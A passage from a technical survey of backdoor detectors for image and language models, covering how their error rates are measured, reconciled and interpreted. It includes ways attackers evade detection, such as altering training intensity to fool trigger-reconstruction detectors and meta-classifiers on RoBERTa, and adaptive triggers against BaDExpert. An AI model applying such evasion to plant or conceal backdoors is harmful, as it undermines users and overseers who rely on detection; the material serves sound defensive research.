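Against the word trigger, STRIP-ViTA flagged 6.2% of triggered reviews and 5.0% of clean ones, hardly better than flagging at random. ONION, which looks for words that make a text less natural, caught most of the word triggers but also flagged almost a fifth of the clean reviews.

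BDMMT, Wei and colleagues' detector, plants three backdoors in copies of the suspect model and makes 100 slightly damaged versions of each copy. The damage tends to change predictions on triggered texts less than predictions on clean ones. A small network learns this difference from the defender's triggers, on the assumption that the attacker's trigger will behave similarly. BDMMT worked well when the defender had planted the same kind of trigger as the attacker. On short news texts with the character trigger, it caught every attack but also wrongly flagged 17.7% of clean texts.

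Wei and colleagues counted only triggered texts on which the attack succeeded and clean texts that the model classified correctly. The FRR would probably be higher in a running service, which also receives clean texts that the model misclassifies, because a detector may be more likely to reject those texts.

Input detectors' summary scores can also be misleading. On Yelp reviews with the sentence trigger, ONION flagged 84.2% of triggered texts and 84.5% of clean ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are triggered), was still 0.61, below the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything in a test set that is half triggered. The paper's AUC figures appear to come from a single threshold, since they match (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. They can't be compared with AUCs calculated across all thresholds,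 such as those of Xian and colleagues.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on how to score a detector. *TED-LaST* (2025) fixes the false rejection rate (FRR) at 5%, which it treats as acceptable in practice, and mainly reports precision and F1. Kou and colleagues aim for an FRR of at most 1%. In a service that handles a million clean inputs a day, the difference is at least 40,000 false alarms daily.

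The choice also affects which detectors seem to work. Kou and colleagues implanted five kinds of backdoor in a small open model used as an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and deciding where to click. One detector they tried, much like SCM, measures how far the agent's internal state is from its usual range. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean steps, it flagged 98% to 100% of the triggered ones. At 1%, it still worked against a patch in a fixed corner but failed against a patch that moved around the screen and made the agent click on it.

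Kou and colleagues' own detector, IDEA, uses the distance at the looser setting as a first filter, then runs two tests. It gives the agent instructions to click on other things and checks whether the agent's internal state changes as much as it should. It also blurs parts of the screen one at a time to see whether any has too much influence. A trigger that has taken over should make the instructions matter too little or give one part of the screen too much influence, but a trigger that shows neither sign would get through. Kou and colleagues say they chose the form of the score after seeing all five attacks, so IDEA's FAR on a sixth kind might well be higher. The triggered screens in their test came from recordings used in training and the clean ones didn't, which could also affect the results.

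STRIP, a seven-year-old detector, caught 93.7% of the fixed-patch attacks in a separate test, with a false rejection rate of 1.1%. Attacks that adapt to what is on the screen are harder to catch. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a defence based on a language model caught only 38% of such attacks and flagged 28% of clean cases.

For models that write text, *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that many services already produce. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens (words or parts of words), and the large model accepts or rejects them, which is faster than having the large model write everything. When a backdoor fires, the large model starts writing what the attacker wants. A clean draft model doesn't predict this text, so the large model rejects more of its proposals. SpecGuard compares each query's acceptance rate with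 the rate on clean traffic, which adds almost no computation, and raises an alarm if the query's rate is unusually low.

Wen and colleagues also derive a limit on how well an attacker can hide. Measure the difference between two models' predictions by the total variation distance, which is 0 if they assign the same probabilities and 1 if they have nothing in common. The expected acceptance rate is 1 minus the distance between the large model and the draft. Write D for that distance on clean queries, and δ for how far a successful attack moves the large model from its clean behaviour. Then

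drop in acceptance rate ≥ ASR × δ − 2D

If the backdoor works on 90% of triggered queries, δ is 0.9 and D is 0.3, the acceptance rate must fall by at least 21 percentage points, from 70% to 49% or less. An attacker who wants a smaller drop has to settle for a lower ASR or a less drastic change in behaviour. With a weaker draft model, where D is 0.45, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any drop. Even a guaranteed drop doesn't determine the FAR, because the acceptance rate also varies between clean queries and the threshold has to allow for that.

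SpecGuard can miss attacks if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, or if harmless text after the attacker's output brings the average back up. False alarms can increase when users ask different kinds of questions. Wen and colleagues suggest recalibrating as traffic changes and giving special attention to the first tokens of an answer. They measure performance by AUROC, using pairs of queries that are identical except for the trigger. This is a clean comparison, but operators would still need to determine what FRR to expect on their own traffic.

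## Error rates of detectors that judge whole models

An operator can estimate an input detector's false rejection rate (FRR) from an afternoon's traffic. A detector that judges whole models takes much more work to test, because every test case is a trained network. Its FRR is the share of clean models it flags, and its false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of backdoored models it passes.

Gao and colleagues needed only one network to test STRIP on 4,000 images of digits. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 networks for each kind of trigger to compare their model detector, CBD, with other detectors, so each miss changed the FAR by five percentage points. They left Tiny ImageNet out of that comparison because training the networks would have taken too much computation.

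The rates also depend on which models the tester built. Nobody has a representative sample of the backdoored models that real attackers have released, so testers make their own, choosing the attack, the network, the poisoning rate and the length of training. In one experiment, Xiang and colleagues kept generating new attacks until each had a success rate of at least 90% and lowered the network's accuracy by no more than 2%. This is a sensible definition of a working backdoor, but the resulting FAR doesn't cover backdoors that work only half the time.

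### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse looks for a shortcut. In a clean network, it usually takes a large change to make every image read as a 7. In the MNIST network with the square trigger, a small square is enough. So the smallest change that sends all images to the target label can't be larger than the attacker's trigger, while the other labels should need much larger changes. The method has four steps:

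1. Pick a label t and search for a patch that turns clean images into t. The patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers it. The search minimises loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|, where |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term makes the patch effective and the second keeps it small. The search adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.
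2. Repeat this for every label, which gives one candidate trigger per label.
3. Find the median size of the candidates and the distance of each size from it. The median of those distances, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, is a measure of spread that one extreme value barely affects.
4. Divide each candidate's distance from the median by this spread to get its anomaly index. Flag the model if a candidate smaller than the median has an index above 2.

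The published code for *Neural Cleanse* (2019) includes a backdoored traffic-sign network as an example. The candidate triggers for its labels had a median size of 64.47 and a spread of 13.24. The candidate for label 33 had a size of only 16.12, which gave it an index of (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24, or 3.65, and label 33 was the only one flagged.

The detector applies the threshold of 2 to each label and flags the model if any label crosses it. A normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations below the mean about 2.3% of the time. If the candidate sizes in a clean network were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 21% with 10 labels and 63% with the 43 labels of GTSRB. Real sizes may not be independent or normally distributed, but a threshold that rarely flags any one clean label can still flag many clean models.

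Later papers often use Neural Cleanse as a baseline, and their results are hard to reconcile. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) present newer detectors. Both papers test Neural Cleanse, as Xiang and colleagues did, on CIFAR-10 networks with a small patch as the trigger.

| Test | Network | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Small custom network | 20% | 65% |
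| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18 | 0% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | VGG16 | 0% | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG16 | 5% | 92% |

The choice of network can't explain all of this, since the last two rows use the same architecture. The thresholds also differ. Zhang and colleagues found that the published thresholds of Neural Cleanse and several other detectors worked extremely poorly on their models. They used 30% of the clean and backdoored models to set new thresholds that caught as many backdoors as possible while keeping the FRR below 5%. This should have helped Neural Cleanse, since a real buyer has no labelled set of models with the attacker's backdoor, but it still missed 92% of the backdoors.

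The detection rate depends even more on the attack. On ResNet18, Xu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged all 20 networks with the BadNets patch, but none of the 20 with Input-Aware and none of the 20 with Bpp, which hides its trigger in slight changes to the colours. Neural Cleanse searches for one small patch that works on every image, and neither Input-Aware nor Bpp uses one.

Xu and colleagues summarise each detector by its average accuracy over clean and backdoored models, which can mislead a buyer because the clean models get only a sixth of the weight. Unicorn, which looks for a wider range of triggers than Neural Cleanse, scored 78.6% to Neural Cleanse's 60.6%. But Unicorn flagged 20 of the 60 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged none.

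The detector BAN slightly changes a network's weights in the direction that most increases errors on clean images. A backdoored network then tends to give many images the backdoor's target label, while a clean one makes fewer and more varied errors. In its developers' tests, BAN flagged none of the 60 clean networks and missed 10 of the 300 backdoored ones.

### A detector with a guarantee

CBD, the detector by Xiang and colleagues, comes with a proof that it will catch certain attacks. The proof relies on two properties that attackers usually want. The trigger should change the image only slightly, so people don't notice it, and still work when the image is noisy. If a triggered image is close to the clean one, and the model assigns most of the images around it to the target class, then the model must also assign some of the images around the clean one to that class.

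CBD measures this as follows:

1. Take one correctly classified image from each of the K classes and make 1,024 noisy copies of it, using random noise with standard deviation σ.
2. Record what share of the copies the network assigns to each class, and average the shares over the K images. The largest average is the local dominant probability. In a clean network it should be close to 1/K, because most copies stay in their own class. A backdoor pulls copies of many images into the target class and raises it.
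3. Train a number of clean networks, called shadow models, on the small held-out set and compute the same figure for each.
4. Flag the suspect network if its figure is higher than almost all of theirs. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, it has to exceed at least 95 of them.

Write s for the cut-off from step 4. Let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the K images, and π the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still get the target label. CBD is certain to flag the network if

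Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Xiang and colleagues used σ = 1.14 on CIFAR-10. If s were 0.4 and the trigger survived noise 95% of the time, the guarantee would cover every trigger with Δ below 1.14 × (1.645 + 0.253), or 2.16. If it survived only 70% of the time, the limit would fall to 0.89. Fainter and sturdier triggers are therefore easier to catch with certainty.

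A buyer can't check this condition because she doesn't know the trigger. If the model passes, though, she can conclude that any backdoor of the kind the proof covers has a fairly large or fairly fragile trigger.

To see how many attacks the guarantee covers, Xiang and colleagues built 50 attacks with faint random triggers on each of four data sets. With the best settings they tried, CBD caught 98% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee covered all of those. On Tiny ImageNet it caught 72%, but the guarantee covered only 40%. The FRRs were 6% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on Tiny ImageNet. The guarantee is much weaker for the ordinary *BadNets* square, which changes a few pixels a lot. On traffic signs, CBD caught 90% of those attacks, but the guarantee covered only 15%.

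The proof also limits the FRR, assuming that shadow models tend to have a higher local dominant probability than properly trained clean networks. Xiang and colleagues found this on all four data sets, probably because the shadow models see so little data. With many shadow models, the limit approaches the chosen 5%. But a few shadow models with extreme values can push the cut-off too high, so CBD has an option to ignore the highest ones. Ignoring the top fifth raises the limit to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%. On CIFAR-10, this increased the share of *BadNets* attacks caught from 50% to 75% and the measured FRR from 0% to 25%.

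The guarantee doesn't cover attacks with several triggers or targets. CBD also can't detect WaNet, the attack that warps the image slightly, because WaNet's trigger stops working when noise is added. Xiang and colleagues point out that an operator can therefore defend against WaNet by adding a little noise to every input, which sharply reduced the attack's success rate in their test.

### BARBIE

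BARBIE has no guarantees, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack. It needs only the suspect network and some networks known to be clean, and no images.

It cuts the network roughly in the middle and works with the internal activity at that point. For each label, it constructs activity that the second half of the network, g, assigns to that label. It then mixes the activity for two labels, b and k, and finds the point at which the output switches:

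score(b→k) = the smallest β for which g((1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k) = k

A high score means that b is hard to displace. In one CIFAR-10 example, a patch backdoor raised the target label's average score from around 0.5 in a clean network to 0.65. The Input-Aware attack lowered it to 0.17, because each of its triggers works on only one image. BARBIE therefore looks for both unusually high and unusually low values. It computes several statistics from the scores and compares them with a slightly widened version of the range found in the clean networks.

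To test BARBIE, Zhang and colleagues trained 200 backdoored networks for each attack on each of four small data sets, and 200 clean ones per data set. BARBIE wrongly flagged between 0.29% and 3.65% of the clean networks (the FRR). The share of backdoored networks it missed (the FAR) was at most 9% for source-agnostic attacks and close to zero for Input-Aware. Source-specific attacks were harder to detect, and BARBIE missed 16% of the CIFAR-10 networks with a source-specific blended trigger. Its worst result was against DRUPE, an attack on networks that learn from unlabelled images, where it missed up to 26%.

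These results are strong, but a buyer might not match them. One setting controls how far BARBIE suppresses the other labels when it constructs the activity for a label. Raising this setting from 0 to 0.5 increased the average share of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that BARBIE caught from 41% to 97%. A buyer who has only clean networks can't observe that improvement, so she has to trust that the published value suits her models. The amount of widening also matters, and Zhang and colleagues chose it separately for each data set. Without any widening, the FRR was between 16% and 22%.

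If a defender downloads the reference networks she assumes are clean, some of them may have backdoors. When 5% of the reference networks had a backdoor, BARBIE still caught at least 77% of the backdoored models in every test, with an FRR of no more than 7%.

### How many models a test needs

Most tests are far smaller. In a case study within their review, Abad and colleagues poisoned 10 models and ran Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN on them. The detectors caught the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks when those attacks worked, but missed the clean-label attack Narcissus. Four of BAN's five designers also worked on the review, so unfamiliarity with BAN probably doesn't explain why it missed Narcissus.

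The Narcissus and AdvDoor attacks did not work well on MNIST, and Abad and colleagues consider low detection reasonable there. A model trained on poisoned data may ignore the trigger. Passing that model as clean is an error if "backdoored" means trained on poisoned data, but correct if it means that the model responds to the trigger.

Suppose a detector flags all 10 backdoored models in a test of this size. If its true FAR is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So with 95% confidence, the tester can say only that the detector misses no more than about a quarter of such models. The same formula gives the limit for larger tests:

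| Backdoored models, all caught | Highest FAR still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

By this standard, Neural Cleanse's perfect score on 20 ResNet18 networks is compatible with a FAR of 14%. Showing that a FAR is below 1% requires testing 299 backdoored models without a miss. The formula also works for the FRR, with clean models instead of backdoored ones. Abad and colleagues mention no clean models in the case study, and without any, we can't estimate how often the three detectors would raise false alarms.

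All of this assumes that the test models are a random sample of the ones the detector will face. Two hundred networks with the same architecture, attack and training settings give a precise FAR for that combination, but an attacker can use a different one.

### Backdoors trained harder or more gently

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, showed that an attacker may need to change little to evade detection. They first tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, from the TrojAI competition. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, reconstruct the trigger much as Neural Cleanse does, but with words. The third, a meta-classifier, is a small model that learns to recognise backdoored networks from statistics of their weights.

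| Detector | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 4% | 19% |
| DBS | 17% | 31% |
| Meta-classifier | 0% | 31% |

They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, an older language model often used for classification. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure, and the tasks were judging sentiment and recognising hate speech. They trained each backdoor in three ways:

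- **Moderate** training used typical settings. They poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%.
- **Aggressive** training used the same data but a learning rate five times higher, and ran for 200 epochs.
- **Conservative** training poisoned only 0.5% of the data, halved the learning rate and also stopped at 70%.

Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier went from catching every backdoored hate-speech model to catching none. PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors in the sentiment models even with moderate training.

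Yan and colleagues looked into the reasons using the sentence trigger. A detector that reconstructs triggers follows the slope of the loss downwards and relies on the assumption that the true trigger has a low loss. The loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training but about 5.0 after conservative training, so the detector could reach the trigger and still fail to identify it. Aggressive training made the loss around the trigger almost flat, which left no useful slope to follow. It also moved the weights so far that they no longer resembled those of the backdoored models used to train the meta-classifier.

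The attacker in this experiment did not need to know how the detectors worked. He only had to change ordinary training settings, and he had little reason to prefer the typical ones, which suit people who want a strong backdoor quickly. Changing these settings can raise the FAR but not the FRR, which depends on other people's clean models.

The study tests only classification on one fairly small model, so the same trick might work differently on a large model that writes text. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on backdoors of varying intensity. That should help against these two variations, though an attacker could change many other settings.

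### When few models have a backdoor

Test sets often contain at least as many backdoored models as clean ones. Backdoored models probably make up a far smaller share of a public collection, so a model flagged there is less likely to have a backdoor. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a buyer screens 100,000 models with a detector whose FRR and FAR are both 5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
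|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 1.9%. In a test set that is half backdoored, the figure for the same detector would be 95%. If b is the share of all models that have a backdoor, the general formula is

share of flagged models with a backdoor = b(1 − FAR) / [b(1 − FAR) + (1 − b)FRR]

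Reducing the FRR would help much more than reducing the FAR, because even a FAR of zero would add only five true alarms to nearly 5,000 false ones. The FRR would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged models to be backdoored. That share would be roughly a quarter at BARBIE's lowest FRR, 0.29% on traffic signs, and less than 3% at its FRR of 3.65% on CIFAR-10.

Such a low FRR is also hard to confirm. By the sample-size formula, showing that it is below 0.1% requires testing almost 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and Zhang and colleagues had 200 per data set.

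The buyer could run a second detector on the flagged models. If its false alarms were independent of the first one's, only one clean model in 400 would fail both checks, and about a quarter of the models that failed both would have a backdoor. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because a clean model with odd weights or one unusually easy label may well set off both detectors.

A pass is more informative. Only five of the 94,910 models that passed have a backdoor, so the risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. A buyer with plenty of alternatives can discard every flagged model and lose only 5% of the clean ones. Someone who needs one particular model has a harder decision if it is flagged, because the chance that it has a backdoor is still only about 2%.

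The rate of one in 1,000 is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. If a buyer had good reason to think that one in ten of a supplier's models was backdoored, about 68% of the models flagged would be backdoored. The detector is the same in both cases, so the buyer can't judge how much a flag should worry her from tests of the detector alone.

### Scanners for language models

Neural Cleanse tries every label in turn, but a model that writes text has no short list of labels to try. The attacker might want insecure code, a hostile reply or compliance with harmful requests, and the person running the detector doesn't know which to look for.

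In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), it combines three signals based on how triggers affect a model's internal behaviour. AI News says it searches for "memory leaks and attention anomalies" (attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects a language model's next one). The scanner needs the weights and the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces for the model, so a customer who can only send queries to a company's model can't use it.

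The scanner only detects backdoors. AI News notes that the main option after it flags a model is to discard that model, and that the method has no formal guarantees, a tradeoff that lets it handle the number of models on public hubs. The lack of guarantees makes it closer to BARBIE than to CBD.

The Hacker News reports that the scanner keeps "a low false positive rate". A tool meant to work at that scale needs a very low one. On a hub with a million models, 1,000 of them backdoored, an FRR of 1% would produce 9,990 false alarms and at most 1,000 true ones. Users who followed the advice to discard flagged models would throw away about ten or more clean models for every backdoored one.

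A tester can measure the FRR of such a scanner on language models she downloads, which saves her the work of training them. But she can't be sure that they are all clean, so if the scanner flags one, she may not know whether the flag is a false alarm or the model has a backdoor.

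## What a detector's error rates imply for attack success and accuracy

A detector's error rates alone don't determine how often attacks succeed or how many clean inputs get the right answer. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that the detector accepts, while the attack success rate (ASR) is the share for which the model outputs the attacker's target label. A triggered input can get past the detector and still fail to produce that label. Similarly, the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, while benign accuracy is the share that the model labels correctly. Rejecting a clean input loses no correct answer if the model would have misclassified it.

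If the operator refuses every flagged input, the detector's error rates, together with the model's own attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy, give a range for ASR and a range for accuracy with the detector in use.

### From missed inputs to successful attacks

Researchers measure the model's own ASR, a, on the same triggered inputs as the FAR, but with the detector switched off. Once the operator refuses flagged inputs, the ASR is the share of triggered inputs that the detector passes and the model assigns the target label.

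Both can't happen more often than either one does, so the ASR after refusal is at most the smaller of a and the FAR. There is also a lower limit. If the trigger works on 80% of inputs and the detector passes 30%, the shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the inputs must belong to both groups. In general:

max(0, a + FAR − 1) ≤ ASR after refusal ≤ min(a, FAR)

In STRIP's MNIST experiment, the trigger worked on 99.86% of stamped digits. With the FRR set to 1%, the detector passed 37 of 2,000 stamped digits, or 1.85%. The trigger should fail on about three of the 2,000, so the network would classify at least 34 of the 37 as 7s. The ASR after refusal is therefore between 1.71% and 1.85%. When a trigger almost always works, the FAR and the ASR after refusal are nearly equal, which is probably why people confuse them.

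When a trigger is weak, the same detector error rates can allow a wide range of attack success rates (ASR) after refusal. Suppose the trigger works on 500 of 1,000 inputs and the detector passes 500 of the 1,000. If it passes only the 500 on which the trigger fails, no attack succeeds. If it passes the 500 on which the trigger works, the ASR after refusal is 50%, the same as with no detector. Any ASR between 0% and 50% is possible. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested a trigger this weak, a faded one that worked 51.6% of the time. A partly successful repair could leave a similar trigger.

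It's tempting to multiply, which gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. That is right only if the detector passes the same share of triggered inputs whether or not the trigger works on them (in statistical terms, if the two events are independent). There is often reason to doubt this. STRIP recognises a trigger by its hold over the prediction, so it should tend to miss triggers that don't work, and the true figure would then be below the product. An attacker who has tuned a trigger both to work and to evade the detector could push it above. One formula always holds:

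ASR after refusal = a × (share of working triggered inputs that the detector passes)

But anyone who can calculate the last term has the triggered inputs and can simply count the successful attacks.

### From false alarms to lost answers

The same reasoning applies to clean inputs. Write b for benign accuracy. The detector accepts a share 1 − FRR of clean inputs and the model labels a share b correctly, so the two groups must overlap by at least b + (1 − FRR) − 1, which is b − FRR:

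max(0, b − FRR) ≤ share of clean inputs accepted and answered correctly ≤ min(b, 1 − FRR)

For the MNIST network, b is 98.86%, so an FRR of 1% gives a range of 97.86% to 98.86%. (Gao and colleagues aimed for 1%, and the actual share of rejected digits may differ a little.) The top of the range would require every rejected digit to be one the network misreads. That's unlikely because STRIP rejects images whose predictions stay confident after blending, and the network probably reads most of those correctly. Multiplying b by the 99% of digits that are accepted gives 97.87%, almost the bottom of the range.

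Accuracy can't fall by more than the false rejection rate (FRR), so an operator can treat the FRR as the worst-case loss. She can also measure the actual loss on clean labelled images.

### Missed inputs that do no harm

FAR and ASR can differ widely when a trigger is source-specific. The backdoor that Gao and colleagues built to turn seven CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" worked on only 12.4% of trucks. If a detector passed every truck image with the trigger, its FAR on trucks would be 100%, but the ASR on trucks after refusal could not exceed 12.4%.

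Suppose someone stamps the trigger on 1,000 images from each of the nine classes other than horses. At the rates measured for this network, the trigger would work on about 7,195 of the 9,000, nearly all of them from the seven source classes. A detector that flagged exactly those images would stop every attack, but it would pass the other 1,805, giving it an FAR of 20%, much higher than STRIP's on MNIST.

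Gao and colleagues suggest that stamped ships and trucks can count as clean inputs, since the attacker never meant the trigger to work on them. Under that definition, a detector that flags one raises a false alarm. When Gao and colleagues examined STRIP's entropies on this network, they stamped only images from the source classes, so their test included no stamped ships or trucks. Xie and colleagues make a similar choice in their goal, which is to reject the triggered inputs that fool the model.

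Harmless misses can occur with ordinary triggers too, and they made up most of STRIP's misses on one small, less accurate network. The trigger worked about 99% of the time on that network, so harmless misses were at most about 1% of triggered images. If they were most of the misses, the FAR was below about 2% and the ASR after refusal was below about 1%.

### How to count a refusal

The lower and upper limits above treat a refused clean input as a wrong answer and a refused triggered input as a failed attack. Xie and colleagues score detectors this way so that they can compare them with defences that always give an answer. Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, take a different view of clean inputs. They argue that a false rejection reduces how many inputs the service gets through, but not its accuracy. In effect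 this leaves refusals out of the denominator:

accuracy on accepted inputs = (share of clean inputs accepted and answered correctly) / (1 − FRR)

Their experiments show how much depends on the choice. They trained a filter called VIF, which compresses an image and rebuilds it to try to remove any trigger, and used it in two ways. As a defence, VIF passes the rebuilt image to the model, and the user gets the resulting label. As a detector, the model classifies both the original and the rebuilt image, and VIF rejects the input if the labels differ. The table shows how each version affected networks without a backdoor. CelebA is a set of face photographs, which the network sorted into eight classes.

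| Data set | Accuracy without VIF (%) | Accuracy lost with the defence (points) | FRR of the detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.57 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| GTSRB | 99.63 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.71 | 7.81 | 12.30 |
| CelebA | 78.82 | 3.74 | 17.74 |

Do and colleagues point out that the last two columns would be identical if the network classified every clean image correctly, because every changed label would then be a new mistake. On CelebA, the filter changed the label of 17.74% of the images, but accuracy fell by only 3.74 points, so at least 7% of all images must have been misclassified before the filter changed their labels.

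The defence and the detector give the same answer when the original and rebuilt images get the same label. When the labels differ, the detector refuses to answer, while the defence gives an answer that may be right. So the detector can't be more accurate than the defence if refusals count as errors. On CelebA, the defence classified about 75% of clean images correctly, and the figures imply that the detector classified between 68% and 75% correctly. If refusals are left out, the detector's accuracy rises to between 83% and 91%, which is higher than that of both the defence and the original network. Do and colleagues recommend the detector for uses where accuracy matters most, which makes sense only if refusals are left out.

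Attack success rate (ASR) is misleading when it leaves out refused inputs. In the MNIST test, the network would classify about 92% or more of the accepted stamped digits as 7s. An ASR of 92% makes STRIP look nearly useless, although it stopped more than 98% of the stamped digits.

For clean inputs, the better convention depends on what happens after a refusal. A door camera can take another picture, but a car that refuses to read a stop sign may drive past it. For the car, even counting a refused triggered input as a failed attack is too generous to the defence, because an attacker who wanted the car not to stop may have succeeded. Reporting the FRR alongside the accuracy lets readers convert between the conventions.

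A refusal also never recovers the correct label, so robust accuracy after refusal can't exceed the FAR. This matters less if the correct label was beyond recovery anyway. When Do and colleagues used 23-pixel-wide patches on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, the detector missed 6.81% of the triggered images and refused 14.07% of clean ones. The VIF defence held ASR to 7.22%, but accuracy on the triggered images was almost 78 points below the network's accuracy on clean ones, because too little of the picture was left to rebuild. An operator facing such patches would therefore lose little by refusing.

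### BaDExpert

BaDExpert, the detector by Xie and colleagues, has results in both pairs of measures, so it can serve as a check on the inequalities. It works in three steps:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy gently on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy forgets the normal task but keeps the backdoor, which makes it a "backdoor expert".
2. Fine-tune a second copy on clean images with the correct labels, which weakens the backdoor and keeps the normal task.
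3. For each new input, take the label that the original model gives and divide the second copy's confidence in that label by the expert's. Refuse the input if the ratio is low.

If the model labels a triggered image of a dog "cat", the expert agrees with that label and the second copy tends not to. For a clean image of a dog, the expert should disagree with the model's label and the second copy should agree. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 clean images for the fine-tuning by default.

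Against WaNet, which warps the image, BaDExpert caught more than 97% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. Without the detector, the network had an accuracy of 93.1% and an ASR of 93.7%. By the inequalities, the ASR after refusal was therefore between 0% and 3%, and the accuracy between 92.1% and 93.1%. The measured values were 2.0% and 92.2%. Accuracy was close to the lower limit, so the network would have correctly classified nearly all the clean images that BaDExpert refused.

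Accuracy and ASR also set lower bounds on a detector's error rates. STRIP, one of the rival detectors in the same tests, lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 94.1% to 84.8%, so it must have refused at least 9.3% of the clean images. Its ASR after refusal averaged 48.7% over 12 attacks, so its average FAR must have been at least 48.7%.

BaDExpert averaged an accuracy of 92.3% and an ASR of 5.1%, compared with 93.2% and 97.2% without any countermeasure. Its average AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, was 99.0%. But the AUROC was a poor guide to the ASR of individual attacks:

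| Attack | AUROC (%) | ASR without a detector (%) | ASR after refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA (hides a different pattern in each image) | 96.1 | 99.9 | 1.1 |
| Input-Aware | 99.1 | 99.1 | 16.3 |
| Blended | 99.2 | 91.9 | 11.4 |
| WaNet | 99.7 | 93.7 | 2.0 |

ISSBA had the lowest AUROC of all 12 attacks but also one of the lowest ASRs after refusal. One reason is that an AUROC covers every threshold, while an ASR depends on the one in use. The other is that Xie and colleagues calculated the AUROC on noisy, altered copies of the test set and the ASR on the ordinary test set.

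The test images can differ enough to make the numbers incompatible. Activation Clustering, one of the rivals, groups inputs by the network's internal activity. Against WaNet, it left accuracy at 93.1% and cut ASR from 93.7% to 23.8%. If accuracy didn't fall, the only clean images the detector refused were ones the network got wrong, which are at most 6.9% of all clean images. It also caught at least 69.9% of the triggered images. A detector with those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.699 × 0.931, or 65%, on the same images, but the paper reports 47.2%. A reader therefore can't always derive one pair of measures from the other, even when one paper reports both.

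Xie and colleagues also designed an attack to get past BaDExpert, in which the attacker adjusts the trigger until the backdoor expert barely responds to it. This lowered the AUROC to 87.0%, but it also weakened the trigger, which had an ASR of 73.5% before any refusals. Their main results for these adaptive attacks don't include the ASR after refusals, so we know only that it was at most 73.5%.

BaDExpert is presumably the "BadExpert" that seemed to have almost no effect in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, where the ASR stayed at 87.9%. A detector that leaves the model unchanged would get a score like that if the experimenters tested the model alone and ignored the detector's refusals. It isn't clear whether that happened, and the harder data set or the default settings could also explain the result.

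### Pruning the model or checking its inputs

Neural Cleanse offers a more direct comparison, because its reconstructed trigger can be used for either a defence or an input detector. Do and colleagues tested both, using clean images stamped with that trigger. For the defence, they ranked the neurons in the second-last layer by how much more active they were on the stamped images than on the clean ones, then pruned from the top until accuracy fell by a set amount. For the detector, they took the 1% of neurons in the same layer that were most active on stamped images, and flagged any input that activated them too strongly.

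The table shows the ASR after pruning and the FAR of input checking, both in per cent. The first figure in each pair is for a 5% limit on accuracy loss or FRR, and the second is for a 10% limit. "Patches" is a version of the *BadNets* attack with 20 different patches, and "Photos" blends one of five faint pictures into the whole image.

| Attack | Data set | ASR after pruning | FAR of input checking |
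|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | MNIST | 0 / 0 | 4.75 / 3.25 |
| Patches | CIFAR-10 | 0 / 0 | 78.90 / 0.65 |
| Patches | GTSRB | 48.23 / 48.23 | 0.40 / 0 |
| Patches | CelebA | 26.73 / 7.63 | 0 / 0 |
| Photos | CIFAR-10 | 0 / 0 | 56.90 / 0.40 |
| Photos | GTSRB | 51.74 / 51.74 | 0 / 0 |
| Photos | CelebA | 96.21 / 83.62 | 11.60 / 2.35 |
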